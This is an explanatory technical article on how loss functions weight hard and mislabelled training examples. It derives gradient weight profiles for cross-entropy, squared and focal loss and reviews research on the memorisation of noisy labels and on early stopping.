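# How loss functions weight hard and mislabelled training examples, and how that weighting affects the memorisation of wrong labels

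## How a loss function sets the pull of each training example

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are formulas with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training adjusts those parameters using examples, each of which pairs an input with a label, the class that an annotator or an automatic process gave it. Some labels are wrong. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, Hu and Ma (2026) list human error, automated labelling and weak supervision (labels taken from indirect evidence) among the causes. They note that deep networks tend to memorise the wrong labels eventually, which makes them perform worse on new inputs.

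How soon a network memorises wrong labels depends partly on the loss function, the formula that turns a prediction and a label into a penalty. Training lowers the average penalty, and the slope of the penalty determines how hard each example pulls on the network's parameters. For a large family of losses, this pull can be calculated exactly from the probability that the network currently gives to the label attached to the example alone.

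### Logits, probabilities and gradient descent

For every input the network computes one raw score per class, the logit. Write z_j for the logit of class j. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + ... + exp(z_K)), for K classes.

A network with three classes might give a photograph logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the photograph is labelled "horse", the probability of that label, written p, is 0.09. p always refers to the attached label, even if that label is wrong. An example is hard, in the sense used here, if p is low. This could happen because, for instance, the photograph shows a horse in fog, or because it shows a cat mislabelled as a horse.

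Gradient descent improves the network in small steps. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and each step subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a constant called the learning rate, from the parameters. In practice, each step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples, so an example with a larger gradient shifts the parameters more. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, compares each example's influence on the parameters to a force on an object.

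### One direction, many weights

Consider any loss f(p) that depends only on the labelled probability and falls as p rises. Cross-entropy, −log p, is the usual choice, and mean absolute error, 1 − p, is a well-known alternative. The chain rule gives the gradient at the logits in two steps. The loss responds to p at the rate f'(p), which is negative. And p responds to the logits at these rates, which follow from differentiating the softmax:

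- p(1 − p) for the logit of the labelled class;
- −p p_j for the logit of any other class j.

Let 1[j = label] stand for one when j is the labelled class and zero otherwise. Multiplying the two steps together gives

gradient at logit j = −f'(p) p (p_j − 1[j = label]).

At the labelled logit the size of this is the weight profile,

W(p) = −f'(p) p (1 − p).

The entries for the other classes also add up to W(p), because their probabilities add up to 1 − p. Dividing the gradient by W(p) leaves −1 at the labelled logit and p_j/(1 − p) at every other logit, neither of which depends on f. In the example above, a descent step on the logits therefore raises "horse" by one unit and lowers "cat" by 0.73 units and "dog" by 0.27 units for every loss of the form f(p). The choice of loss affects only the size of the unit.

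Wang, Kodirov and colleagues (2019), in *Derivative Manipulation for General Example Weighting*, found this shared direction in four common losses and concluded that the losses perform differently only because the gradient's magnitude differs. Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, also separate direction from magnitude, but they do it using a margin, defined as the labelled logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits. p is a fixed increasing function of this margin. The margin's gradient is the shared direction, and the choice of loss affects only the multiplier on it. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, also give the general formula for W(p) and apply it to language models. Their printed logit gradient has the opposite sign, which is the sign of the descent step.

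Ou and Zhang point out that this result does not cover normalised cross-entropy, which divides the cross-entropy for the attached label by the sum of the cross-entropies for all possible labels. This loss depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes, so it does not reduce to a weight on the common direction.

### The recipe on the squared loss

Take f(p) = (1 − p)². Its derivative is −2(1 − p), so

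W(p) = 2p(1 − p)².

This weight is zero at p = 0 and p = 1. Its slope, 2(1 − p)(1 − 3p), changes sign at p = 1/3, where the weight peaks at 8/27, or about 0.30. Moderately hard examples therefore have the strongest pull under this loss. An example at p = 0.01 has a weight of only about 0.02.

Li and colleagues prove that the pull can peak only at p = 1/2 or below for a convex loss, one whose curve bends upwards like this one, and only at 1/2 or above for a concave loss. The factor p(1 − p) comes from the softmax and is symmetric around 1/2. A convex loss is steepest at low p, so it can only shift the maximum towards lower p.

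Published weights for the same loss often differ by a constant factor. Wang, Kodirov and colleagues use the L1 norm of an example's logit gradient, the sum of the absolute values over all classes. This is exactly twice W(p), so their weight for squared loss is 4p(1 − p)². *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning*, an earlier paper from the same group (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2019), also defines absolute error as 2(1 − p), which doubles that loss's weight again. Here W(p) always means the size of the gradient at the labelled logit, for a loss written without that extra factor. Such constants multiply every example's pull equally, so they don't change the relative weights of examples. But in plain gradient descent they act like a change of learning rate, which can distort comparisons of how fast models learn under two losses. Ou and Zhang therefore rescale every profile to a maximum of one.

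### Why the gradient at p gives a different picture

Some papers apply only the first step of the chain rule and compare losses by f'(p) alone. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) wrote the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the parameters as −1/p times the gradient of p, and that of absolute error as −1 times the gradient of p. They inferred that absolute error "treats every sample equally" because its multiplier is constant.

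Their algebra is correct, but their conclusion doesn't follow, because the gradient of p also varies greatly across examples. It contains the softmax factor p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Wang, Hua and colleagues made this objection and instead compared the gradients with respect to the logits, whose size is proportional to p(1 − p) for absolute error and 1 − p for cross-entropy.

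Under the squared loss, an example can have a large gradient with respect to p but a small one with respect to the logits. The size of f'(p) is 2(1 − p), so it is largest for the hardest examples. It is 1.98 at p = 0.01 and 1.33 at p = 1/3. At the logits, the order of these two examples reverses, with a gradient of 0.02 at p = 0.01 and 0.30 at p = 1/3. When p is close to zero, the softmax is almost flat, so a small change in the logits hardly changes p and has little effect on the loss, even though the loss is steep in p.

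The gradient with respect to the logits is the one to use, because the softmax has no parameters of its own. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients, works from the loss back towards the input, so the gradient passes through the logits before it reaches any parameters, and by then it already includes the factor p(1 − p). The probabilities must also add up to one, so the network cannot change p without changing at least one other probability.

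The older reading has persisted, and *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (2023) still plots the gradient with respect to the labelled probability, f'(p). This gradient is useful for comparing two losses at the same p, because the softmax factor cancels when we take the ratio of their gradients with respect to the logits. We can therefore infer from f'(p) that cross-entropy stresses very hard examples more than absolute error does, but not which examples a given loss stresses most.

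### What the weight leaves out

To get the gradient with respect to the parameters, the chain rule multiplies the logit gradient by the network's Jacobian, which gives the rate at which each logit changes with each parameter. The Jacobian differs from input to input and does not depend directly on the choice of f(p). W(p) is therefore one factor in an example's effect on the network.

The output gradient can be a good guide to the size of an example's effect on the parameters. In *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018) wanted to estimate each example's full parameter gradient with little computation, so that training could focus on the examples that matter most. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, and compared the sampling probabilities implied by the last-layer gradient with those from the full gradient. Over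 16,384 points, the squared errors summed to 0.002, compared with 0.017 for probabilities based on the loss value. They explain that common ways of initialising and normalising networks keep the internal signals at a similar scale across inputs, so most of the variation arises at the output. They measured the Euclidean length of the output gradient, which for any loss f(p) lies between W(p) and about 1.41 times W(p). However, the experiment used cross-entropy-style training on clean labels, and the result concerns only the length of the gradient.

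The direction of the gradient also matters. Ren trained a network on handwritten digits and found that one update on a "4" changed the predictions for a "9" far more than those for a "0". Similar inputs have overlapping Jacobians, so a pull on one example also changes the predictions for similar examples, and an example's p can rise or fall without any contribution from its own label.

Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, show that the Jacobian can account for most of a method's resistance to wrong labels. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a variant of gradient descent that shifts the parameters slightly uphill on the loss and takes the gradient from there. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, with 30% of the labels wrong, its best test accuracy was 17% higher than that of ordinary training. The shift increases the relative weight of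 correctly labelled examples, and in a linear model, where the Jacobian is the input, this reweighting is the only effect. In deep networks, Baek and colleagues applied the shift to one factor at a time and found that shifting only the Jacobian kept almost all of SAM's gain, while shifting only the logit factor gave a marginal gain. This experiment changed the optimiser and kept the loss fixed, so it does not show that a different W(p) would make little difference, but it does show that not every gain in robustness comes from the weights.

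### Wrong labels and how to count the memorised ones

Researchers studying memorisation need to know which labels are wrong, so they usually add the errors themselves to a clean dataset. The noise rate η is the share of training labels that are wrong. Symmetric noise spreads the wrong labels evenly over the other classes, so with K classes, each wrong class receives a share η/(K − 1) of each true class's examples. In a ten-class problem with a noise rate of 40%, about sixty of every hundred cat photographs keep the label "cat", and four or five get each of the nine other labels. Under asymmetric noise, the wrong label depends on the true class, so all forty mislabelled cat photographs might be labelled "dog".

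A quoted noise rate can overstate the share of labels that are actually wrong. Wang, Kodirov and colleagues warn that some experimenters draw the replacement label from all classes, including the true one, so a nominal 40% in a ten-class problem makes only 36% of labels wrong. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) describes symmetric noise this way in its text, but its formula spreads the full rate over the other classes. The gap can be larger with asymmetric noise. CIFAR-100 has twenty groups of five related classes, and in the recipe that Wang, Kodirov and colleagues follow, two classes in each group exchange labels with probability r. This affects only forty of the hundred classes, so r = 0.4 produces 16% wrong labels overall.

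Both kinds of planted noise change labels without regard to the individual input. Real annotators are more likely to mislabel ambiguous or degraded inputs, as *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out. Planted noise therefore separates hard examples from mislabelled ones more cleanly than real annotation does.

A loss function is symmetric if its values, summed over all possible labels for one input, give the same constant whatever the network predicts. The term describes the loss, not the label noise. Absolute error is symmetric because it is proportional to 1 − p_j, where p_j is the predicted probability of class j, and the sum of 1 − p_j over K classes is always K − 1. The squared loss (1 − p_j)² is not symmetric, because with two classes its sum is 0.5 when the network predicts an even split and 1 when it gives one class a probability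 of 1.

Wang, Hua and colleagues measure memorisation directly. After training, they run the network on the noisy subset, the wrongly labelled part of the training set, and count how often it predicts the wrong label it was trained on. A network that always predicts the true class scores zero, but a low score can also come from a network that has learned very little, since random guessing among ten classes scores about 10%. They therefore also report accuracy on the clean subset, where low accuracy indicates underfitting, and accuracy on a separate test set.

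### A two-group snapshot

A small piece of arithmetic makes the profiles comparable. Imagine 100 training examples at a point where the network has learned the main patterns but not yet the errors. Sixty are correctly labelled and sit at p = 0.95. Forty are mislabelled and sit at p = 0.05. The share of the total weight that falls on the mislabelled forty is

40 W(0.05) / (40 W(0.05) + 60 W(0.95)).

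For the squared loss, W(0.05) is 0.090 and W(0.95) is 0.0048, so the share is 93%. The peak at 1/3 gives no protection here because the share depends only on the ratio of the weights at the two values of p. These numbers are idealised, because real examples are spread over the whole range of p. The share also adds the sizes of pulls that may point in different directions and partly cancel.

At the start of training, however, the network gives every label a similar probability, near 1/K, and Katharopoulos and Fleuret note that in the first iterations all examples have gradients of roughly equal size. When every p is the same, W(p) cancels from the formula, and the mislabelled 40% of examples carry about 40% of the weight under any loss. The loss still affects how strong the pulls are. Under the squared loss, each example starts with a weight of 0.16 when there are ten classes (p = 0.1) and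 0.02 when there are a hundred (p = 0.01), an eighth as much.

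## Cross-entropy: correct labels are learned first, then wrong labels take over the gradient

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* that deep networks can fit a training set even if its labels are random. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, describe this as a challenge to theories that explained performance on new inputs purely by limits on a model's capacity. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network fitted its training labels well, even though a network that can fit random labels could in principle memorise wrong ones from the first step. They conjectured that networks learn the patterns in clean data first. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023) point out in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority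 Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks* that this left open how and why it happens.

Later work on cross-entropy answers much of that question. The network learns correct labels first because the gradients from correctly labelled examples point in similar directions. Wrong labels later dominate the gradient because, under cross-entropy, an example's gradient shrinks as the network learns it.

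### The cross-entropy profile

Cross-entropy is f(p) = −log p. Its derivative is −1/p, so

W(p) = (1/p) p(1 − p) = 1 − p.

The steepness of the loss at low p exactly cancels the flatness of the softmax there, so the weight rises linearly as p falls, to a maximum of 1 at p = 0. An example at p = 0.01 has a weight of 0.99, compared with 0.02 under the squared loss. The gradient at logit j is p_j − 1[j = label], the prediction minus the label.

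This weighting makes early training fast. With ten classes, every example starts at about p = 0.1 and has a weight of 0.9. With a hundred classes, the starting weight under cross-entropy is 0.99, whereas the squared loss starts with a low weight.

In the two-group snapshot, the forty mislabelled examples have a weight of 0.95 each, or 38 in total. The sixty correctly labelled ones have a weight of 0.05 each, or 3 in total. The mislabelled examples therefore receive 38/41, or 93%, of the weight. Their share was the same under the squared loss, but only because 0.05 and 0.95 are equally far from 1/2. If the mislabelled examples had p = 0.01 instead, their share would still be 93% under cross-entropy but 73% under the squared loss.

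### Why the correct labels win at first

In the earlier example of a hundred cat photographs with 40% symmetric noise, sixty are labelled "cat" and four or five have each of the other labels. At the start of training, every photograph has a weight of 0.9, so the mislabelled ones have 40% of the total weight.

Each correctly labelled photograph pulls the "cat" logit up by 0.9, and each mislabelled one pulls it down by 0.1, the probability that the network gives to "cat". The totals are 54 up and 4 down. The few photographs labelled "dog" pull the "dog" logit up by about 4 in total, but the other 95 or so pull it down by nearly 10. The wrong labels are spread over too many classes to outweigh the other labels on any single logit, so the network's predictions for the whole group move towards "cat".

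Adding up pulls like this assumes that a step on one cat photograph changes the predictions for the other cats in the same way. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin examined this assumption for networks with two classes and one raw score h. The gradient of the loss for an input x is

(q − y) ∇h(x),

where q is the predicted probability of class 1, y is the label (0 or 1), and ∇h(x) is the gradient of the raw score with respect to the parameters. Since q lies between 0 and 1, the factor q − y is negative for y = 1 and positive for y = 0. The other factor, ∇h(x), does not depend on the label. Flipping a label therefore reverses the example's gradient. Before training, q is about 0.5, so the reversed gradient also has about the same length as the original.

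They proved, for two-layer networks of infinite width, that the smaller the angle between two inputs, the closer their ∇h vectors are. They measured a similar relation in networks with up to five layers. Images of the same class tend to resemble each other, so the gradients of correctly labelled images point roughly the same way, and those of mislabelled images point roughly the opposite way. On zeros and ones from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 30% of the labels wrong, the angle between the summed gradient of the correctly labelled images and that of the mislabelled images was close to 180 degrees.

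If the two sums are exactly opposed, the mislabelled examples only cancel part of the clean gradient. At a noise rate η, the update is the same as with fully correct labels, but with the learning rate multiplied by 1 − 2η. With 40% wrong labels, training initially runs at a fifth of its normal speed. Each step lowers the loss on the clean subset and raises it on the noisy subset, because the network also learns to predict the true classes of the mislabelled images.

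The early advantage of correct labels comes from their number and the alignment of their gradients. It doesn't depend on the shape of the cross-entropy profile, because any loss of the form f(p) weights all examples equally while they share the same p.

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a small fully connected network on MNIST with cross-entropy at several rates of symmetric noise. At 80% noise, 20 of every 100 images of a digit have the correct label and each wrong label appears on about nine, so the correct label is still the most common. After five epochs (passes through the training set), the network predicted the true class for 83% of the mislabelled training images. At 100% noise, no image has its correct label, so the network learned to avoid the true class. Its final test accuracy was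 0.5%, well below the 10% that guessing would give. The networks in the two cases started from the same weights, and only the mix of labels on similar images differed.

The advantage also shrinks if the wrong labels are consistent with each other. In one version of their experiment, Baygorrea and Gomes gave every mislabelled image the label of the next digit. At a 40% noise rate, the network predicted the wrong label for 21% of the mislabelled images after one epoch, compared with 0.8% under symmetric noise. A network whose predictions ignore which images are mislabelled would be expected to reach 19%, so little of the 21% came from memorising individual labels. Accuracy on the wrong labels, the usual measure of memorisation, can therefore overstate it when noise is asymmetric. In some cases, networks also learn the wrong labels first.

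### How the weight moves to the wrong labels

The balance of pulls changes as the network becomes more confident that the photographs show cats. Under cross-entropy, the average pull of a group of similar examples on logit j is the share of the group labelled j minus p_j. If the network cannot yet tell the photographs apart, this pull reaches zero when the network's predictions match the label shares, which are 0.6 for "cat" and about 0.044 for each other class.

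At that point the sixty correctly labelled photographs pull "cat" up by 0.4 each, and the forty mislabelled ones pull it down by 0.6 each. Both totals are 24, so they cancel and the prediction for the group as a whole stops changing, even though the factor 1 − p has raised the mislabelled photographs' share of the summed weight from 40% to about 61%.

The measurements of Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin fit this account. They tracked the length of the clean subset's gradient divided by that of the noisy subset's gradient, within one true class. If both subsets have the same average ∇h and the network gives the true class an average probability q, this ratio is

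(1 − η)(1 − q) / (ηq).

With 40% noise, the ratio starts at 1.5 for two classes (q = 0.5) and 13.5 for ten (q = 0.1), and it reaches 1 when q = 0.6. In a fully connected network trained to separate sevens from nines with 40% noise, the measured ratio started at around 1.5 and fell steadily to around 1, at or before the epoch with the lowest test error. Error on the mislabelled examples, measured against their wrong labels, rose from 50% towards 100% until then and fell towards zero afterwards. The ratio also fell steadily up to the best stopping point in a convolutional network on MNIST and a residual network on CIFAR-10.

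Baygorrea and Gomes also report evidence for this. At 40% noise, their network's test accuracy peaked at around epoch 5, and its mean confidence (the average of its highest predicted probability) was 0.61 at around epoch 6. The two-group snapshot's value of p = 0.95 for clean examples is therefore too high for a network at its best epoch under this much noise. The snapshot is still useful for comparing losses, but the mislabelled examples' share of the gradient is probably closer to 61% when wrong labels start to take over.

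The theory of Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin assumes that the noisy subset's gradient stays exactly opposed to the clean subset's and shorter than it. Under this assumption the loss on the noisy subset can only rise, so memorisation can begin only when the assumption fails. To memorise a wrong label, the network must treat two similar cats differently. It can do this because ∇h is never quite the same for two photographs. Each photograph's gradient has a component specific to that image, which the components it shares with other images cannot cancel.

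In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-34, a 34-layer residual network, with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10. They randomised 40% of the labels, which makes about 36% wrong by their formula for symmetric noise. The network first learned to predict the true class, even for many of the mislabelled images, and later switched to predicting the wrong labels for those images.

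They also plotted the size of the logit gradient at the true class. For a mislabelled image this is the probability that the network gives to the true class, and for a correctly labelled image it is one minus that probability. With ten classes these start near 0.1 and 0.9. The correctly labelled images therefore dominated the gradient during early learning. Their gradients shrank as the network learned them, until the mislabelled images dominated and the network memorised their wrong labels.

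### A theorem for two clusters

Liu, Razavian and colleagues proved that early learning and memorisation also occur in a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers. Each input is v for one class or −v for the other, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, where v is a fixed vector of length one. The best boundary between the classes is perpendicular to v. With probability Δ, a coin flip replaces an example's label, so about Δ/2 of the labels are wrong.

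In high dimensions, the noise in a single input has length about σ√d, which is much longer than v. The noise points in a different direction for every input, but all inputs share the component along v. The first gradient descent step adds up the inputs, each with a sign given by its label. Averaged over n examples, the shared components give a term along v of size proportional to 1 − Δ. The noise mostly cancels, leaving a term of size proportional to σ if d is close to n.

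The theorem has these conditions:

- σ is below a constant that depends only on Δ.
- The ratio d/n lies between 1 − Δ/2 and 1 while both numbers grow.
- Training is gradient descent on the cross-entropy of the whole dataset, with a small fixed learning rate and a random start.

Let T be the first step at which the classifier's parameter vector has a component of at least 0.1 along v. With probability approaching one, three things then hold:

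- **Early learning.** Before T, the cosine of the angle between the descent direction and v is at least 1/6. The share of mislabelled examples that the classifier assigns to their true class rises from about 50% to more than 99.99%.
- **Shifting weights.** Between the start and T, the mean squared weight falls for correctly labelled examples and rises for mislabelled ones. Each changes by at least 0.05, on a scale where both start near 1.
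- **Memorisation.** If training continues indefinitely, the classifier fits every label, including all the wrong ones.

The second conclusion establishes only that weight has shifted towards the mislabelled examples by T. For small σ and a small learning rate, the typical weight at T in the proof is about 0.9 for correctly labelled examples and 1.1 for mislabelled ones. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the mislabelled examples then have about 23% of the total weight. Wrong labels dominate only after T, and the theorem does not establish when.

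The proof of memorisation counts the ways a flat boundary can divide n points in d dimensions, without tracking the weights on the examples. It shows that when d/n is above 1 − Δ/2, some boundary almost certainly fits the given labels. Gradient descent on cross-entropy is known to find such a boundary whenever one exists. In this model, the classifier first moves in the right direction because most labels are correct, and it can later memorise the wrong ones because there are enough dimensions to fit them. The weights link the two phases, because the clean examples' weights shrink as the classifier learns them, which reduces the gradient along v.

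The conditions are sufficient but probably not necessary. The paper's simulation went through the same two phases with 50 points in 100 dimensions, which is outside the permitted range of d/n. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin likewise found that test error fell and then rose in kernel machines, which learn a weighted sum of fixed similarity functions.

### How quickly networks memorise wrong labels

Baygorrea and Gomes measured the timing. Their network had two hidden layers of 512 units, and they trained it for 200 epochs with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. The table gives means over ten runs at each rate of symmetric noise.

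| Noise rate | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Final test accuracy | Epoch at which 10% of wrong labels are memorised | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 85.5% | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 65.9% | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 43.0% | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 20.0% | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 |

Test accuracy peaked several epochs before the network had memorised a tenth of the wrong labels. The network took about the same time to memorise half of them whatever the noise rate, but much longer to memorise the last ones at 80% noise. Final test accuracy was within six percentage points of the share of correct training labels, so the memorised errors carried over to new images at almost the same rate as they occurred in training.

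The network had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels by epoch 200, but with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and momentum, every run reached 99.9% accuracy on the noisy training labels, typically by about epoch 120. The network also memorised wrong labels more easily when the other labels followed a pattern it could learn. When all labels were drawn at random from the ten classes, it needed about 34 epochs to fit half of the wrong ones and had fitted 86% by the end of training.

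The results on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothing, were close to these. Both datasets are easy, however, and the timing is different for a larger network trained on harder images.

### What the gradient directions add

Bathula and Joshi looked at directions more closely. They computed each example's gradient with respect to the last layer, subtracted the average gradient, and measured how the remaining variation divides among perpendicular directions. If s_k is the share in direction k, the effective rank is

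exp(−Σ s_k log s_k).

Variation spread evenly over thirty directions has an effective rank of 30, and variation along a single line has an effective rank of 1.

In a ResNet-18, a smaller residual network, trained on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with 50% symmetric noise, the effective rank rose while the network was memorising wrong labels, peaked at around epoch 52 of 100 on average, and then fell. The peak was higher with more noise, increasing from 29 with clean labels to 63 at 20% noise, 79 at 40% and 97 at 60%. In these noisy runs, the rank completed the first fifth of its total rise about 28 to 43 epochs before test accuracy had dropped by three percentage points.

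The two-part account predicts this rise and collapse. Gradients of clean examples share a few directions. As the weights of the clean examples shrink, the scattered gradients of the mislabelled examples make up more of the variation, until the network has fitted those examples too. The full trajectory is an empirical finding. The paper's proofs cover only a single moment of training and give conditions under which mislabelled examples raise the rank.

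Effective rank does not isolate direction completely. Multiplying all gradients by the same constant leaves it unchanged, so the collapse cannot come from a uniform shrinking of the gradients. But an example with a larger gradient still counts for more than one with a smaller gradient, and a shift of weight towards mislabelled examples can raise the rank without any change in direction. Two further results help to separate the effects:

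- Bathula and Joshi computed the rank for each subset separately, which removes the effect of weight moving from one subset to the other. At its highest, the noisy subset's rank was about twice that of the clean subset.
- They removed examples one at a time to see how much each contributed to the rank at its peak. Mislabelled examples that the network had already memorised made up 96% of the top hundred contributors. Correctly labelled examples with a high loss, which have a large weight under cross-entropy, made up less than 1%.

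The second result is more informative because the examples with the greater weight contributed less. However, it uses current loss to measure difficulty, which the paper acknowledges is imperfect. The memorised examples must also have retained some gradient, because an example's contribution shrinks roughly with the square of its gradient's length.

The pattern also held for human errors. In the noisiest label set of CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by human annotators, about 40% of the labels were wrong, and the mislabelled examples made up 94% of the top hundred contributors. The rank peaked at 59, well below the 79 for symmetric noise at a similar rate, probably because people confuse the same few pairs of classes, so their errors point in fewer directions. The pattern was weaker in a vision transformer, where mislabelled examples made up 69% of the top hundred when half of all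 labels were wrong.

### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training before memorisation sets in. Early stopping leaves W(p) unchanged and keeps the network from before the wrong labels dominated the gradient. The potential gain is large. In the experiments of Baygorrea and Gomes, test accuracy at the final epoch was 31 percentage points lower than at the best epoch with 40% noise, and 66 points lower with 80% noise.

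That epoch is hard to find without clean labels. Training loss doesn't help, because it keeps falling as the network memorises. Stopping when the loss levelled off led to drops of 29 and 65 points at the same two noise rates, hardly better than not stopping.

Held-out examples work much better, even if their labels are just as noisy as the training labels. Suppose the network's true accuracy on them is a. Under symmetric noise with K classes, a correct prediction matches the noisy label with probability 1 − η, and an incorrect one matches it with probability η/(K − 1). The expected accuracy on the noisy labels is therefore

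(1 − η)a + η(1 − a)/(K − 1).

The noisy accuracy increases with the true accuracy, a, as long as the correct label is the most common one, so both should peak at the same epoch. Choosing the epoch with 1,000 noisy held-out examples lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points at 40% noise and 2.0 at 80%. The choice is harder at high noise because, by the formula with ten classes, a one-point gain in true accuracy raises the noisy accuracy by 0.56 points at 40% noise but by only 0.11 at 80%, which sampling error can easily hide. With 500 held-out examples, the drop at 80% noise grew to 3.8 points.

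Another method, Label Wave, needs no held-out data. It counts how many training images change their predicted class from one epoch to the next. This number falls as the network learns the main patterns and rises when memorisation starts to change its predictions. Stopping training at the first minimum lost 0.1 points at 40% noise and 1.1 at 80%.

Early stopping also ends training on clean examples that the network has not yet learned. With clean labels, the MNIST network improved until around epoch 109 and reached 98.6% accuracy. With 40% label noise, it had to stop at around epoch 5, with 96.5%. Some of this gap comes from the noise itself, and MNIST has few hard examples for early stopping to miss. The alternative is to change the gradients so that training can safely continue. Liu, Razavian and colleagues do this with early-learning regularisation, an extra loss term that keeps the clean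 examples' gradients from fading and counteracts those of the mislabelled ones.

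## Focal loss, and why a hard example cannot be told from a wrong one by its probability

Early-learning regularisation counteracts the shift of weight towards hard examples, whereas focal loss deliberately increases it. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced the loss for programs that find objects in photographs. A one-stage detector classifies about 100,000 locations in each image, and background locations can outnumber objects by a thousand to one.

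Most of the background is easy. A patch of sky at p = 0.95 has a weight of 0.05 under cross-entropy, but a thousand such patches have a total weight of 50. An object that the detector misses, at p = 0.05, has a weight of 0.95, which is less than 2% of the total. Giving the object class a larger weight helps somewhat, but it does not distinguish easy background from hard background.

Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as p rises:

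f(p) = −(1 − p)^g log p.

With g = 0, focal loss is the same as cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues got their best results with g = 2, which cuts the loss a hundredfold at p = 0.9 but at most fourfold below p = 0.5. In the sky example, the missed object's share of the weight rises from 2% to 75%. Their detector, RetinaNet, was more accurate than all other detectors at the time and as fast as earlier one-stage ones. They pointed out that focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss, which gives less weight to examples with large errors because they may be outliers.

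### The focal profile

The product rule gives

f'(p) = g(1 − p)^(g−1) log p − (1 − p)^g / p,

and multiplying by −p(1 − p) gives

W(p) = (1 − p)^g [(1 − p) − g p log p].

*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia et al., 2020) derives an equivalent result, writing the focal gradient as the cross-entropy gradient times (1 − p)^g − g p(1 − p)^(g−1) log p. With g = 2, this multiplier is greater than one whenever p is below about 0.30. Focal loss is always smaller than cross-entropy, but its gradient is larger on the hardest examples because raising p reduces both factors of the loss, (1 − p)^g and −log p. The size of the gradient with respect to the labelled class's logit, which is (1 − p) times the multiplier, peaks near p = 0.06, at 1.13.

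In the two-group snapshot, focal loss gives each mislabelled example a weight of 1.13 and each correctly labelled one a weight of 0.0004. The totals are 45 and 0.02, so the forty mislabelled examples receive 99.95% of the weight. A mislabelled example has about 3,000 times the weight of a correctly labelled one, compared with 19 times under cross-entropy.

### Measured damage from wrong labels

The measured differences between the two losses are small, although these numbers imply that focal loss should do badly with wrong labels. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) also warned that focal loss's emphasis on misclassified examples could be counterproductive on noisy data. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) compared the two losses on several datasets in *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, and Hu and Ma (2026) made the same comparison with similar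 networks. The table gives their test accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy (2020) | Focal (2020) | Cross-entropy (2026) | Focal (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no added noise | 90.4 | 89.6 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 75.9 | 74.6 | 74.8 | 74.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 60.3 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 57.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 40.9 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 38.5 |
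| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 75.0 | 74.6 | 73.6 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 41.4 | 40.8 | 40.0 | 40.9 |

The largest gap is 2.7 percentage points, and focal loss was already 0.7 points behind in that comparison without added noise. On the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10N, Hu and Ma found 61.8% for cross-entropy and 61.9% for focal loss.

Ma and colleagues used a mild setting, g = 0.5. Even so, the 40 mislabelled examples in the snapshot get 97.6% of the weight, and a mislabelled example gets 60 times as much as a correctly labelled one.

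Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, tested g = 2 but measured how well the trained networks could find wrong labels, rather than test accuracy. They scored this with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged labels that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong labels that get flagged). With 40% noise, focal loss scored higher than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 (0.80 against 0.77) and slightly lower on MNIST (0.96 against 0.97). These results also show no sign of damage in proportion to the profile.

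### Why the damage is smaller than the profile suggests

Part of the answer is that test accuracy late in training would differ little even if one loss memorised the wrong labels sooner. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, both losses end near 60%, the share of correct labels, as expected of networks that have memorised most of the wrong ones.

This can't be the whole explanation. In Ma and colleagues' tests on MNIST with 40% asymmetric noise, accuracy was still well above the share of correct labels, but focal loss did better, with 91.2% against 85.7%. The runs varied by two to three points.

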